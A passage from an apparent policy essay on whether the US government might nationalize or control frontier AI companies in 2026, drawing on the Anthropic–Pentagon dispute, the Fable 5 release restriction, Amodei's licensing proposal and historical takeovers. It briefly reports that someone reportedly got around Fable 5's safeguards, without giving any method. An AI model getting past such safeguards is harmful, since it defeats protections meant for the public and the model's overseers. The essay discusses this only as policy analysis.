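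| Restriction on Claude Fable 5 | June | Release control | Yes, but temporary |
| Trump's talk of equity stakes | June | Minority ownership | No, only an idea |
| White House accord | September | Self-regulation | No |
| Amodei's five principles | November | Licensing and a veto | No, only a proposal |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the terms of sale. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified systems and accepted lawful national security work, except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits. The Cairo Review describes this as the kind of conflict that could lead to nationalization, because the armed forces may not accept a supplier's veto over something they depend on. NCR and the Navy's codebreakers also refused the military after World War II, and the Navy found another supplier. The Pentagon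 could do the same while several companies make comparable models.

The June executive order rejected mandatory licenses but let developers give the government 30 days of access to new models before release for classified testing. The White House had withdrawn a slightly different version in late May. Some AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access, so it may be less voluntary than it looks.

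The restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, was more forceful. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards but gave no details. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The license requirement that followed took the product off the market, at least temporarily, without any change of ownership. The government reportedly relied on a warning from Amazon's cloud business, which suggests companies that rent out computing power could become informal regulators.

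On June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar argument days earlier. Even a small stake would now be expensive. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, 5% of its outstanding shares would have cost about $65 billion, seven times what the government paid for almost 10% of Intel.

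In late September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. Amodei notes that it recommends steps like one his company had already promised, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with almost the same access as employees. By early December Congress had passed no law to enforce any of it.

### Did the AI companies ask the government to stop them?

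On November 30, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the most powerful AI companies were "begging to be slowed down or stopped." The statements behind their column are more varied, and only Amodei clearly asked for the government to have the power to block models.

He proposed five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks before they train, use or release a new frontier model, and the government or approved outsiders would test and audit it. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Models above a given level of ability would have to meet safety standards set for that level. Authorities could halt training, internal use or release if a model posed unacceptable risks or missed those standards.

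Anthropic had previously asked that regulators be able to block releases. A month earlier, in the column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) mocked the company for proposing that regulators block only models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Amodei's November proposal would go further by also covering models that a company uses only internally.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers their ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards, but does not call for a government veto, as Amodei does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that there was "no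 path forward without regulation."

Amodei also opposes a pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. His proposal is closest to the reactor licenses of 1954, under which companies owned reactors but needed the government's permission to run them. Under his proposal, AI would still count as release. It would move toward partial takeover only if officials used the veto to decide what companies should build, not just to block models that are too dangerous.

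Critics doubt that the plan would work as Amodei intends. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, called it "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the rules and small ones can't. The blogger thezvi, who supports stricter rules, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could game the risk assessments, and says that evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised. If both are right, the law could burden small companies without giving the government much control over the large ones.

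### China's approach

The Chinese government has more power over private companies than the U.S. government does, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls its approach state steering. Officials can require companies to register their models, decide who gets computing power, set standards, buy from favored firms and pair private developers with state-owned ones. A full takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who make the companies useful, and a 2025 law reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of the economy. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider seizure mainly if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably try tighter licenses and direct instructions first. Much of this control would count as soft nationalization, but direct instructions on what to build would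 be closer to partial takeover, whoever held the firm's shares.

### The closest historical cases

The telephone and communications satellites score the same as AI on all six variables, and neither stayed entirely private. But the government took over the telephone system during a world war, under a postmaster general who had long wanted public ownership, and no U.S. government department has a comparable plan for AI.

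Communications satellites are a better comparison because the decision came in peacetime, during a rivalry with another great power. Trump's "partnership" could resemble Comsat, which was owned by private investors but had some directors appointed by the president. But several companies compete in frontier AI, so the fear of monopoly that helped create Comsat is weaker.

Two other cases each differ from AI on one variable. Recombinant DNA was cheap, and it stayed private. Synthetic rubber emerged in wartime, and the government owned the plants for about 13 years.

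AI matches atomic energy, which AI executives often compare it to, only on capital intensity. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, objects to the comparison because his chips go into video games, medical imaging and logistics, and nobody recommends an atomic bomb to customers. The Cairo Review warns that the analogy could be self-fulfilling, since executives who compare their product to a nuclear weapon make the case for treating it like one.

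### Which scores would have to change?

The table below changes some of AI's scores and shows which of the sixteen cases then come closest.

| Scores changed | Closest cases | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Telephone and telegraph, communications satellites (six scores match) | One takeover, one partial |
| Military salience becomes yes | Telephone and telegraph, radio, nitrogen fixation, communications satellites (five match) | Three takeovers, one partial |
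| Military salience and secrecy become yes | Cryptography (five match) | Release |
| Military salience and secrecy become yes, and the civilian market becomes no | Atomic energy, naval fire control, jet engines, space launch, cryptography, semiconductors (four match) | One takeover, three partial, two releases |

The first change scores AI's military importance today instead of when it emerged. This breaks the dating rule, but it is the score most readers would give. The nearest cases then include three full takeovers, but the government carried out all three during the First World War.

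Adding secrecy to the comparison brings AI closer to cryptography, which stayed private. This is odd, since a need for secrecy should encourage takeover, and it mostly reflects how few cases have such a need. In the last row, which describes the unreleased models, atomic energy is among the closest cases for the first time, but the most common outcome among those cases is partial takeover.

AI's scores already include the strongest reason to expect takeover, which is its high cost. Expensive technologies had a 69% takeover rate, counting partial takeovers as half. But the only two that began after 1945, space launch and communications satellites, both ended in partial takeover. If a technology scores no on capital intensity when investors are willing to pay for it, the evidence from the telephone and the satellite era also weakens. AI would then have the same scores as the telephone, communications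 satellites and recombinant DNA, which had three different outcomes.

A world war would matter more than any change in the six scores, since all five full takeovers involved technologies that were in use or under development during a world war. A collapse of private funding would matter second most, because the government would then have to fund AI or do without it.

### The case for expecting a takeover

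Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the U.S. government would have some kind of project to build superhuman AI. He thought private companies could not protect such a technology from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. He thought the project might look more like a joint venture or a defense contract, and did not expect a simple seizure. AI could then count as a partial takeover or even a release.

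The events of 2026 support part of his argument. The companies themselves now say that some of their models are too dangerous for general release, and the NSA has found a use for one of them. The Cairo Review argues that a company that withholds a model for public safety has already conceded the main premise of state control. The Fable 5 dispute showed that nobody had settled who should decide.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push the government toward stronger control:

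- a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if its developer admits it
- officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand a guaranteed supply
- China makes a breakthrough or pairs its models with its military in a threatening way

The first has partly happened with Mythos, and the third may be under way. The other two would create the kind of urgency that has helped officials win new powers.

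Takeover also has some political support on both left and right. Ackerman wants the government to seize the companies because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted expropriation. But his view of what the government should do is poor evidence of what it will do. Trump's interest in government stakes in companies makes public ownership less of a taboo for Republicans, although critics accuse them of hypocrisy, as in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

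### The case against

The Cairo Review considers a defense-industry model more likely than state ownership. AI companies would stay private but need security clearances, report to the government and give it priority in a crisis. A direct takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law. Truman's Supreme Court loss over his seizure of the steel mills suggests that a president would need clear authority from Congress.

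Price is another obstacle to a takeover. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, roughly a sixth of what the federal government spends in a year. In 1936 the French air minister could not afford the largest engine maker because its stock was worth most of his budget. Congress could take a smaller stake, but a company that large also has the money to fight in court and in elections.

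Small shareholders are a weaker obstacle to a state takeover than they might seem. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is at most about 1.5% of all its shares. The offering itself did not give many more voters an interest in the company, though pension funds and index funds may eventually do so.

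AI companies' engineers could be harder to keep than the factories and patents that governments acquired in earlier takeovers. A government that took over Anthropic would own its computers and weights, but it would need the staff to build the next model. The listing is making thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so many could afford to leave. The government would probably have to offer them generous terms, as France did with its best aircraft designers in the 1930s.

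Takeover could also help foreign competitors. After the Fable 5 episode, customers abroad had a new reason to prefer Chinese open models, which the US government can't switch off. That reason becomes stronger as American control looks more arbitrary.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. The history of radio and the telephone supports his argument in peacetime, when Congress repeatedly rejected such calls, but it also shows that Congress can change its mind within weeks once a war begins.

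Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop put the probability of nationalization at only 4%, but its data included no takeovers of private technologies, and the sixteen cases here include several. The estimate also excludes any takeover that happens after AI can speed up research tenfold.

The case for state ownership depends largely on whether the government wants to use frontier AI or keep others from having it. It can use the models through contracts, as the NSA does now. Keeping them from others is the stronger reason for ownership, but that would be hard to achieve by taking over a few American companies, because open models and Chinese competitors would remain.

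The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), which makes safety legislation more likely, according to the Business Times. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Their bill is stricter than Amodei's proposal but is not a takeover. It would forbid companies to build the most dangerous systems and leave the rest of the industry in private hands.
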